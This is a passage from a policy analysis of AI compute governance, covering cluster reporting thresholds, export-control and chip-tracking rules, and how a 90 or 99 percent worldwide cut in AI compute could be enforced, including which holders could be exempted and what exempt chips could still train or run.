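The order required owners to report the existence, location and computing power of any such cluster, which covers all three degrees of identification. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for these reports in 2024 but never finished them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

US export rules rate chips by total processing performance, which is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800 points. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which limited exports of AI chips to most of the world, exempted orders of up to 26.9 million points (about 1,700 H100s) per recipient per year. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, shortly before most of it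 was due to take effect. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) described it as rescinded by that October.

A newer US rule uses the same unit. Since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed a licence to supply more than 12 million points of performance to companies headquartered in China, Faisal reports. By the same conversion, this is about 760 H100s or 300 Blackwells. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. A licence application should tell the US government about the data centre and its Chinese customers, but a cloud with no such customers does not need to apply, whatever its size.

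The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power to report to a European database each year. At CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per GPU, 500 kW would run about 340 H100s. The EU introduced this rule to improve energy efficiency, so the reports include the data centre's owner, operator and location but not its number of AI chips. Data centres full of ordinary servers must report too, and a tenant with GPUs inside a larger data centre is not named. Inspectors could use the database as a list of buildings to visit, but they would still have to find out which ones held AI chips.

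The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, has proposed the lowest threshold. Its 2025 draft treaty would cover any cluster with more than 16 H100e and require owners to keep such clusters in facilities that inspectors can monitor. No country has adopted the treaty. Two servers with eight H100s each would be exactly at the threshold, and a single server with eight Blackwells would exceed it, at about 20 H100e.

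| Text | Threshold in H100s | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 50,000–100,000 in one data centre | Revoked |
| US AI diffusion rule, 2025 | 1,700 per recipient per year | Rescinded |
| US remote access rule, 2026 | 760 supplied to Chinese companies | In force |
| EU data-centre reporting | 340, if the site holds only H100s | In force |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | More than 16 | Proposal only |

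### Whom each threshold would catch

If governments applied these numbers to every cluster, the 2023 order's threshold would cover very few mid-tier holders. The average CoreWeave site (25,000 to 30,000 H100e), CoreWeave's cluster of 42,000 H200s and JUPITER would all fall below it. Tesla's Cortex, with 81,000 H100e in October 2025, was above the 8-bit version of the threshold but below the 16-bit version.

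If the reporting threshold were 1,700 H100s, the operators of JUPITER, Isambard-AI, LillyPod and most neocloud clusters would have to report. Recursion, with 504 H100s, and a university with 500 would fall below that threshold but above one of 340. Even the draft treaty would not cover the insurance company with two H100 servers, but it would if the company bought a third.

The mid-tier's total compute sets an upper limit on the paperwork, even if the number of owners is unknown. It had at most about 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, so it could not have had more than 80 clusters of 50,000. The same division gives a limit for each threshold. The last column of the next table gives the number of clusters just under each threshold that would together hold 1 percent of the world's AI compute, or 200,000 H100e.

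| Threshold, H100e | Most mid-tier clusters that could exceed it | Unreported clusters needed to hold 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 80 | 4 |
| 1,700 | 2,350 | 118 |
| 340 | 11,800 | 590 |
| 16 | 250,000 | 12,500 |

The real number of reports would be far smaller than the figures in the middle column, because much of the compute is in clusters well above the lower thresholds. A low threshold is appealing because it makes compute harder to hide, as the last column shows. One company could put 200,000 H100e in four data centres and stay just below the 2023 order's limit. Hiding the same amount at sites below 340 H100e would take almost 600 sites and a good deal of money and effort.

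### Checking where exported chips are

Reports are more useful if someone can check them, and the US is close to requiring checks on chips it exports. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify that advanced AI chips have not gone to forbidden destinations.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Act in March 2026. By July, senators planned to include it in the annual defence bill along with two other bills on chip exports, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach all three. The Act had not become law by 4 December, but it probably will, because Congress has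 passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered to the House in June, gives a good idea of what the Act would do. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. This could be a periodic inspection, a statement from a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for, or an electronic location check. Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and could require sellers and others to supply the information. The record would contain most of the information a government would need to shut those chips down.

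The limits in Huizenga's text matter as much for finding mid-tier holders. The text does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips in the US, where CoreWeave, Lambda, Tesla and most of the American laboratories keep theirs. It makes the record of locations optional. It also does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, so the Act would not create anything like Buterin's authorisation chip.

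An electronic location check times a signal between the chip and a trusted server at a known address. The server sends a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that proves its identity. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 km from the server. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look nearer without copying the key.

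This method can usually identify the country. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A circle with that radius covers more than 1,200 square miles and, if centred on Singapore, would include part of Malaysia. Inspectors would still need an address from the owner, which they could then check against the signal.

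On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the US will have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications to judge whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. If the number is about 100,000 and all of them are Blackwells, they provide 250,000 H100e, about 2 percent of the Nvidia compute sold by the end of 2025. The requirement does not apply to American neoclouds, and Nvidia has not said when it will start.

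The broader AI bills before Congress would add little information about who holds AI compute. The newsletter Transformer described three of them in December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Their main provisions deal with testing advanced models, blocking dangerous ones and supervising the companies that develop them. They would cover xAI because it develops models. A neocloud, a trading firm or a university that owns chips but develops no advanced model would have little to report under them.

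### The case for a low threshold

The strongest argument for a threshold in the hundreds of H100s, or lower, is that owners can get under a high one by splitting their clusters. Four sites of 49,000 H100e, with good links between them, could do much of the work of one large site. Counting everything that a company and its affiliates own would help with honest companies, but shell companies would defeat such a rule. A lower threshold makes splitting more expensive whether or not the owners are honest.

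New chips also change the effect of a fixed threshold. A limit of 340 H100e allows 340 Hoppers or about 136 Blackwells, and will allow fewer chips as they improve. It therefore becomes stricter on owners over time but remains a stable measure of capability. A limit in kilowatts allows more compute as chips become more efficient. The EU's 500 kW is enough for about 240 B200s, or 600 H100e, so data centres can already hold nearly twice as much compute without reporting as they could with H100s.

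A government also could not build a register in the first week of an emergency. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record of exported chips should be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the Act's deadlines are too long and that it does not require surprise inspections. The second objection is a good one, because an owner who knew the date of an inspection could move a few racks out beforehand or borrow some to fill a gap.

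### Cost, privacy and small owners

Governments could probably afford a register. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the Act would require ten more officials, at an average of $240,000 a year, or $12 million in total up to 2031. It also puts the cost to private companies below $214 million a year, but this covers only firms that do not need an export licence and would have to supply information on request. For legal reasons, the estimate leaves out what licensed exporters would spend on the security mechanisms, which could be the larger cost.

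A register with a low threshold would need more staff. If one official could process 500 reports a year, 11,800 reports would take 24 officials and cost about $6 million. The extreme case of 250,000 reports would take 500 officials and cost $120 million. That is still small compared with the roughly $80–140 billion that owners would have paid for the 4 million H100e on the register. Inspecting a site would cost much more than processing a report, and nobody could inspect 250,000 clusters regularly.

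In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a former chip designer who supports the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives did not put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

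The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, points to working prototypes on H100s and complains that trade associations want the technology proven at a global scale before anyone may deploy it at that scale. Nvidia has since decided to impose its own software on foreign neoclouds, which makes it hard to argue that the technology is infeasible, though a tool that works with willing customers may still fail against smugglers.

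Privacy is a more serious objection. A trading firm would not want rivals to know how many GPUs it has, and a full list of clusters and addresses would be valuable to spies and thieves. Customers may also dislike software that sends data about their servers to Nvidia. A government can reduce the risks of keeping such a list by recording only the owner, amount, address and a contact, and keeping individual entries confidential, as the EU does with its data-centre reports. It does not need to know what the chips are computing. The list could still leak, and that risk grows with the list's value.

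Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a related worry that foreign buyers will abandon American chips if they regard them as surveillance devices. While good chips are scarce, few buyers can give up American ones. They would have more choice if Chinese chips became plentiful, and Huizenga's text lets Commerce waive the requirements when enough competing foreign chips are available.

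Small owners have the best case against a low threshold. A university group with three GPU servers may have no compliance staff, and its 24 H100e are about a millionth of the world's AI compute. Sellers could register each server when they deliver it, as car dealers often do with new cars, so that the owner would have to act only when it moved, sold or scrapped the machine. Governments could also set two thresholds, requiring registration from 16 H100e and inspections only from a few hundred, which would spare the university group inspections.

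Registration at the point of sale would miss every chip already in use, but those chips' share of the total would shrink quickly if the market kept growing as fast as it did in 2026. If the stock doubled each year and nobody retired any chips, those sold before the register opened would make up half of the total after one year and a quarter after two. Governments would have to find these older chips through owners' declarations and the older sales, loan and electricity records.

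## Whether a 90 percent cut could leave the mid-tier out

A 90 percent cut could leave out universities, public laboratories and most companies' own clusters, but it would have to include most neoclouds and would need China's help. These results use shares for the end of 2025, the latest date with figures for every group.

### The formula

If exempt holders own a share *m* of the world's AI compute, a cut can reach only the rest:

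largest possible cut = 1 − m

To cut the world total by 90 percent, the other holders must together give up this fraction of their own compute:

0.9 ÷ (1 − m)

The fraction reaches 1 when *m* is 10 percent. For a 99 percent cut, the upper end of Buterin's range, the limit is 1 percent.

| Exempt share | Others give up, for a 90 percent cut | Others give up, for a 99 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99% |
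| 0.5% | 90.5% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 90.9% | 100% |
| 2% | 91.8% | Impossible |
| 5% | 94.7% | Impossible |
| 8% | 97.8% | Impossible |
| 10% | 100% | Impossible |

The middle column rises slowly, but the share of chips the other holders can keep running falls quickly. If 5 percent of the world's compute is exempt, that share is 5.3 percent instead of 10 percent.

Every chip that keeps running counts toward the remaining 10 percent, including chips that inspectors cannot find, chips in countries that refuse to join, and chips that a university runs with a permit.

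### Who would have to switch off

Switching off all five hyperscalers would cut the world's AI compute by 71 percent. To reach a 90 percent cut, the other holders, who own the remaining 29 percent, would have to give up about two-thirds of their compute.

The next table adds more groups one at a time. The first four shares come from Epoch AI's ownership data. The figure for the next 15 neoclouds is the most they could own if CoreWeave is right that it is larger than all 15 combined. The figure for other neoclouds assumes that neoclouds own 60 percent of the residual.

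| Group switched off | Share of world compute | Cumulative cut |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 71% | 71% |
| xAI | 3% | 74% |
| CoreWeave | 4% | 78% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 5% | 83% |
| Next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe | Up to 4% | 87% |
| Other neoclouds | 6% | 93% |
| Company fleets, public research and diverted chips | 7% | 100% |

Covering 22 companies and every Chinese company that bought its chips officially would produce a cut of at most 87 percent. Reaching 90 percent would also require covering some of the other neoclouds, which are small or based outside the US and Europe. Nobody has publicly listed most of them.

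The table also shows how much a 90 percent cut depends on China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records and production data that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, counted by location rather than owner. If those shares are right and China refused to take part, every other country would have to shut down all its AI compute to reach 90 percent. The US could not reach 90 percent alone, because shutting down all the compute on its territory would leave 28 percent of the world's compute running.

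### Which groups could be exempt

The next table uses middle estimates. The university figure is a rounded guess of 100,000 H100e, which covers campus clusters and large academic machines such as Isambard-AI. The company figure excludes Tesla, which has by far the largest known fleet.

| Exempt group | Exempt share | Largest possible cut | Others give up, for a 90 percent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 0.5% | 99.5% | 90.5% |
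| All public research, including universities | 1.5% | 98.5% | 91.4% |
| Company fleets except Tesla's | 2% | 98% | 91.8% |
| Public research and those company fleets | 3.5% | 96.5% | 93.3% |
| Neoclouds smaller than CoreWeave | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| All neoclouds | 14.5% | 85.5% | Impossible |
| The whole mid-tier | 18% | 82% | Impossible |

Exempting universities would leave the other holders with about 9.5 percent of their compute instead of 10. Exempting the smaller neoclouds would use up the entire 10 percent, so hospital systems, search engines and banks that run on hyperscalers' AI chips would lose access to all of them.

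Chips diverted to China are the main threat to the smaller exemptions. If they are 3 percent of the world's compute and nobody can switch them off, exempting public research and most company fleets brings the total spared from the cut to 6.5 percent, and everyone else must give up 96.3 percent of their compute. If diverted chips are 8 percent, the top of Epoch AI's range, the 10 percent left after the cut would have room for them and public research, but not for the company fleets as well.

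These combinations are more reliable than the wide range of estimates for company fleets, 1 to 6.5 percent of world compute, suggests. Company fleets, public research, diverted chips and neoclouds together make up the residual, which is 17 percent of the world total, so if one is larger than expected, the others must be smaller. As long as neoclouds own at least half of the residual, the rest of it is at most 8.5 percent of world compute. A cut that included every neocloud could therefore exempt all company fleets and public laboratories, miss every diverted chip, and still reach 90 percent, though the remaining holders would have to give up as much as 98.4 percent of their compute.

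A 90 percent cut could not leave out the whole mid-tier if Chinese companies refused to take part. The cut would leave 10 percent of the world's compute. Those companies' official purchases account for 5 percent and diverted chips for another 3, so only 2 percent would remain for exemptions. That would cover public research, but not the company fleets as well. A university's chance of an exemption depends more on the Chinese government than on how many chips the university has.

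A 99 percent cut leaves room for universities and almost nobody else. All public research, at 1.5 percent, would already exceed the limit.

### With a lower share for the hyperscalers

Nvidia's own division of its customers suggests that the hyperscalers own about 68 percent of the world's AI compute, rather than 71 percent. An Epoch AI newsletter also gave a lower figure, about two-thirds, but this probably reflects a counting error and so isn't independent support. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that, until a correction on 15 April, Epoch had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by about a million H100e. With that extra million, the hyperscalers' 14.2 million H100e would have been 68 percent of the total, close to the newsletter's figure. This explanation is not certain, because Epoch's announcement of 6 April, before the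 correction, already put the share at over 70 percent.

The lower case moves 700,000 H100e from the hyperscalers to the residual and again gives neoclouds 60 percent of it.

| Groups switched off so far | Main case | Lower case |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 71% | 68% |
| + xAI | 74% | 70% |
| + CoreWeave | 78% | 75% |
| + Chinese companies | 83% | 80% |
| + next 15 neoclouds | 87% | 84% |
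| + other neoclouds | 93% | 92% |
| + everyone else | 100% | 100% |

Most of the conclusions still hold. Covering only the hyperscalers is still far from enough for a 90 percent cut, and covering the 22 listed companies plus the Chinese ones falls short by six percentage points instead of three. Public research and most company fleets can still be exempt at the same time.

The smaller neoclouds would now own about 12 percent of world compute. Exempting them was barely possible before, but it is impossible now because a 90 percent cut leaves only 10 percent. Whether everyone else in the residual could be exempted would depend on the neoclouds' share. If neoclouds own 60 percent of the larger residual, the others own about 8 percent of world compute and could be exempted, but if neoclouds own only half, the others own slightly more than 10 percent and could not.

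The choice of unit can matter more than the hyperscalers' exact share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects each region's capacity, measures Epoch AI's ownership data in gigawatts and puts China at around 11 percent instead of 5. A cut defined by electricity would be easier to check from outside, but China's share alone would then exceed the 10 percent that could keep running. Older university clusters would also count for more, because their chips do less computation per watt.

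### Chips that are not yet running

The shares above are fractions of all chips sold, but Buterin wants to reduce *available* compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

Cutting 16 million H100e by 90 percent leaves 1.6 million running instead of 2 million. The exempt share also changes, because supercomputers that are already open count in full while many hyperscaler chips are still in transit. If all the chips in public research and the smaller company fleets were running, their share would rise from 3.5 percent to 4.4 percent, or to 5.8 percent with the longer delay, which is still within the limit.

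The chips in transit are a larger problem. On the three-month estimate, about 4 million H100e were waiting for installation, two and a half times the compute the cut would leave running. An order that switched off working machines but let companies finish installing new ones would fail within months.

### If the mid-tier grows faster than the rest

An exempt group's share of the world total changes whenever it grows at a different rate. If its compute grows by a factor *g* each year and the world's by *G*, its share after *t* years is:

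m × (g ÷ G)^t

Nvidia's latest sales give some reason to expect the mid-tier's share to rise. Revenue from its ACIE category, which covers most of the mid-tier, grew faster over the past year than its data-centre revenue as a whole, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's stock-market filing.

However, ACIE's share of that revenue has stayed at around 45 percent in recent quarters, and Google's chips tend to lower the mid-tier's share of total compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the chip company Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. Some of those were probably for Anthropic, but mid-tier holders are not known to buy TPUs in quantity.

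Suppose the mid-tier's compute nevertheless grew 20 percent faster than the world's each year. Its share would rise from 18 to about 22 percent in one year, and the largest cut that could spare all of it would fall from 82 to 78 percent. The smaller neoclouds' share would rise from 10 to 12 percent. Public research and most company fleets, starting from 3.5 percent, would take almost six years at that pace to reach the 10 percent limit.

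Public research is falling behind. The same *Data Insights* page puts growth in the world's compute capacity at 2.6 times in a year. If that rate applies to the 16 million H100e sold by the autumn of 2025, the total a year later was about 42 million. Public research had roughly 333,000 H100e by then, or 0.8 percent, so all of it might now fit within the 1 percent left by a 99 percent cut. The planned machines would bring it to about 2 percent of the same total, too much for a 99 percent cut but within the 10 percent left by a 90 percent cut.

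### How far back a cut would take the world

Ninety percent sounds close to abolition, but AI compute has grown so fast that it amounts to about two years of growth. If the stock multiplies by *G* each year, a 90 percent cut returns it to its level of this many years earlier:

years = ln 10 ÷ ln G

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which gives 2.1 years. A 90 percent cut at the end of 2025 would have left about 2 million H100e, roughly the level of late 2023. The answer varies with the measure:

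| What is growing | Growth per year | Years undone by a 90 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI compute, 2025 | 3× | 2.1 |
| World compute capacity, latest year | 2.6× | 2.4 |
| OpenAI's compute, 2024 and 2025 | About 4× | 1.7 |
| Capacity for running AI agents, latest year | 4.6× | 1.5 |

The last row uses an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Newer chips have improved more on those measures, so a cut would undo fewer years of progress in running agents than in raw computing.

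Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A 90 percent cut from that last level would leave 170,000, which OpenAI probably passed in the first half of 2024.

A 99 percent cut would undo fewer than twice as many years of growth as a 90 percent cut. The same formula gives twice as many, but growth was faster in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew about sixfold that year and have grown 2.5-fold annually since 2024.

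A 90 percent cut would return only the amount of hardware to its 2023 level. The chips left running could be the newest ones, with three more years of software development behind them, and developers would still know how to train the models of 2026. The remaining compute could also be more concentrated than it was in 2023. A single developer with two million H100e would have more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

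The cut would also have to cover new production. In one quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs with as much compute as would have remained worldwide after a 90 percent cut nine months earlier. Buyers would presumably order fewer chips if they could not run them, but some might stockpile for the end of the pause. If production somehow kept its pace through a two-year pause, ending the pause would switch on nearly seven times as much compute as the world had at the start.

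### Three ways to draw the exemption

Governments could exempt particular owners, clusters below a certain size, or certain types of chip. The table applies each exemption to three typical mid-tier holders, using 1,000 H100e as an example size limit.

| Rule | University with 500 H100s | Small neocloud with 24,000 H100s | Company fleet of 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| By owner | Runs, if research bodies are exempt | Stops, if neoclouds are on the list | Runs or stops, depending on the list |
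| By cluster size | Runs | Stops, unless its clusters are small | Stops, unless its clusters are small |
| By chip type | Stops, apart from gaming cards | Stops | Stops |

Exempting chips by owner fits the estimates best, because the shares describe owners. A government could apply the cut to every neocloud and exempt every university. It could also apply the cut to Tesla and exempt Eli Lilly, whose cluster is about a fortieth the size of Tesla's. But ownership can change quickly. A neocloud could sell its chips to an exempt company and rent them back, or a university could let a frontier lab use its machines. To prevent this, the exemption would have to cover only the chips an owner held on a fixed date before the cut, and only that owner's own work.

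A limit on cluster size treats a small laboratory and a small business alike, and it still works when clusters change owners, but it is hard to decide where to set it. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre had 200,000 H100e in February 2025 and 300,000 that June, with the record doubling every seven months. A limit of 100,000 H100e would stop data centres that large, but CoreWeave's largest known cluster has 42,000 GPUs, so the company might keep most of its fleet running. Twenty clusters just below the 100,000 limit would use up the whole 2 million H100e.

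With a limit of 1,000, it would take 2,000 clusters. Nobody has published a breakdown of the world's compute by cluster size, so the number that exist is unknown. Hyperscalers surely own some of them, and a size rule would exempt those too. It would also stop large public machines such as JUPITER, though a rule based on owners would have had room for all of public research.

Owners could also split their clusters to get under the limit, as they could with a reporting threshold. Splitting would make training large models much harder, but would affect running finished models much less, since that often needs only a few servers.

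A cut could be made by chip type, as in Buterin's signature scheme, which spares consumer hardware and treats all industrial-scale chips alike. Data-centre chips at universities, small neoclouds and companies would all stop. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only dedicated AI accelerators, so exempting consumer hardware would use up none of the 10 percent left running.

Exempting an older generation of GPUs to help universities, such as Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, would make a 90 percent cut impossible. Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hopper GPUs in 2024 alone, equal to more than 13 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The five hyperscalers bought around 1.2 million of those GPUs, so they would benefit most from the exemption.

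The signature scheme does have one large exemption of its own, for every chip made before the rule. If all new AI chips carried the control from a certain day and nobody retired old ones, the share without it would shrink at the rate the stock grows:

| Time after the rule starts | Stock triples yearly | Stock grows 2.6× yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% without the control | 38% without the control |
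| 2 years | 11% | 15% |
| 3 years | 4% | 6% |

The scheme could first deliver a 90 percent cut 2.1 to 2.4 years after the rule began, and the cut would undo the same number of years of growth. A 99 percent cut would take more than four years. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, a 90 percent cut would take 3.3 years.

During that wait, a government could make up the difference with legal orders to the largest owners of older chips. If compute grew 2.6 times a year, the signatures would stop 85 percent of the world's compute two years after the rule began, and the orders would need to cover only another 5 percentage points to reach 90 percent. Universities could then keep their older machines running, but any new ones they bought would stop along with everyone else's.

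## What exempt holders could do with their compute

A 90 percent cut could have left about 2 million H100e running at the end of 2025, somewhat more than OpenAI was using then. Exempt holders would have that compute spread across hundreds or thousands of sites, which would make it hard to train a model as large as the biggest of 2026 but would hardly affect their ability to run existing models. Exempt chips would also attract frontier labs, especially OpenAI and Anthropic, which already rent nearly all their compute.

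### Compared with the largest AI developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned the chips.

| Developer | Compute used, million H100e | 90 percent interval | Relative to an exempt 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 87% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 79% |
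| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 60% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 50% |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 31% |

OpenAI's figure has the best support. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI converts into chips much as it does for CoreWeave. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic's figure is weaker because it relies mainly on an estimate by a competitor, OpenAI, in a memo to investors. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier AI and other work.

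The table counts only chips in use. Counted the same way, the exempt tenth would be about 1.6 million H100e, slightly less than OpenAI used.

A narrower exemption would leave less compute exempt. Public research and company fleets other than Tesla's had about 700,000 H100e, a little more than SpaceXAI used. Public research alone had about 300,000. OpenAI had 386,000 at the end of 2024, the year it released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Public research therefore has enough compute for serious AI development if one organisation controlled all of it, but the compute is divided among dozens of institutions.

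### How long a training run would take

Developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of operations it takes. The time it needs is:

seconds = total operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations. On 10,000 H100s, at 10^15 operations per second each and 40 percent utilisation, a run of that size takes:

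2 × 10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5 million seconds, or 58 days

A machine the size of JUPITER, with 23,536 chips, would need 25 days to train a model of GPT-4's size. Many mid-tier holders could therefore train one during a pause of one or two years.

The largest runs are now far bigger. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Informal estimates put the largest models of 2026 at around 1.3 × 10^27, but these are guesses based partly on the size of the developers' clusters. The next table applies the same assumptions to each size. Its last column covers Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) lists as the largest known AI data centre, at 1.5 million H100e.

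| Training run | Operations | 10,000 H100s | JUPITER's size | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 58 days | 25 days | 9 hours |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | 289 days | 123 days | 2 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 years | 1.7 years | 10 days |
| Largest of 2026 (informal estimate) | 1.3 × 10^27 | 10 years | 4.4 years | 25 days |

The speed of 10^15 operations per second is roughly what an H100 can do in 16-bit arithmetic. Training in 8-bit could halve these times if utilisation stayed the same.

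Aurora, the largest public research machine, could complete a run of Grok 4's size in about nine months and the largest run of 2026 in just under two years. Its scientists would have to give up the whole machine for that time. Developers normally avoid such long runs, partly because better chips and methods become available before the run ends. After a cut, an exempt holder would have less to gain by waiting for them.

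The second row of the table is the most worrying for a cut with exemptions. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

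A machine like JUPITER could do 10^26 operations in four months, but its users would still need Anthropic's methods and data. The final training run is also only part of the work. Epoch AI estimates that experiments used most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. An exempt laboratory could probably repeat a known training recipe much more easily than develop a new one.

### Training across separate sites

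Exempt holders could try to overcome their small size by training one model together. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. A method called DiLoCo reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends the resulting changes to a central computer, which combines them and sends back an updated model.

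In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues at Google (2026) tested a version that also lets sites run at different speeds and drop out. They divided the chips into eight groups and compared the resulting models with ones from ordinary training. The scores below are averages over several benchmarks. The second model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each piece of text.

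| Model | Benchmarks | Ordinary training | Eight separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters | Text | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| 5 billion parameters | Images | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active parameters | Text | 68.4 | 67.9 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active parameters | Images | 54.9 | 55.1 |

The losses were at most half a point, and the groups needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. In another test, the method worked on a mix of two generations of Google's chips. Exempt holders would probably need it to work on mixed chips too. When extra groups joined for part of a run, raising the number from four to as many as 16, training time fell by 38 percent with no clear loss of quality.

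Long connections seem to add little further loss if they are reliable. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over 1,000 km of optical fibre. In a very small model, compressing the updates to five bits per number raised the final error by 0.4 percent. The error rose by 2.4 percent when each site missed a tenth of the exchanges, and by 16 percent when sites missed more than a fifth in long outages. Reddy also adjusted existing language models of up to a billion parameters over simulated links, and the average loss never exceeded 0.1 percent. These runs were short, so they provide little evidence about training a large model from the start.

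The main uncertainty is scale. The Google experiments stopped at 9 billion parameters, far below the size of frontier models, though *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes training a model of more than 100 billion parameters on loosely connected clusters. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker, Nedelkoski and colleagues, 2025) notes that most studies check how well the model predicts text, and that its performance on practical tasks after further training has been studied much less. Large developers already train across sites. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 were each trained on several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, though their developers could afford much better connections than most universities have.

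Exempt holders would need about 52,000 H100s to finish a run of 1.3 × 10^27 operations in two years. Two or three machines like JUPITER would supply that many, and training across so few sites is within what researchers have tested. University clusters of 500 H100s could also supply them, but it would take about a hundred, which is more sites than researchers have tested. Each site must also hold a full copy of the model while training it, so the smallest clusters could not help train the largest models.

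Exempting small, scattered clusters therefore carries much less risk of a frontier training run than exempting a few large machines with the same total compute. Better methods for training across clusters would narrow that difference.

### Running models that already exist

Running a model is much easier to spread across sites than training one. Each copy of a model needs only a single server or a small group of them, and copies in different cities don't have to exchange data. A hundred clusters of 500 H100s can answer about as many questions as one cluster of 50,000.

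For scale, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025 and had around a billion users. If that split held at the end of the year, about 870,000 H100e served those users, or one H100e for every 1,150 users.

| Exempt compute | Users it could serve at OpenAI's ratio |
|---|---|
| University with 500 H100s | 575,000 |
| Public research, 300,000 H100e | 345 million |
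| Full exempt tenth, 2 million H100e | 2.3 billion |

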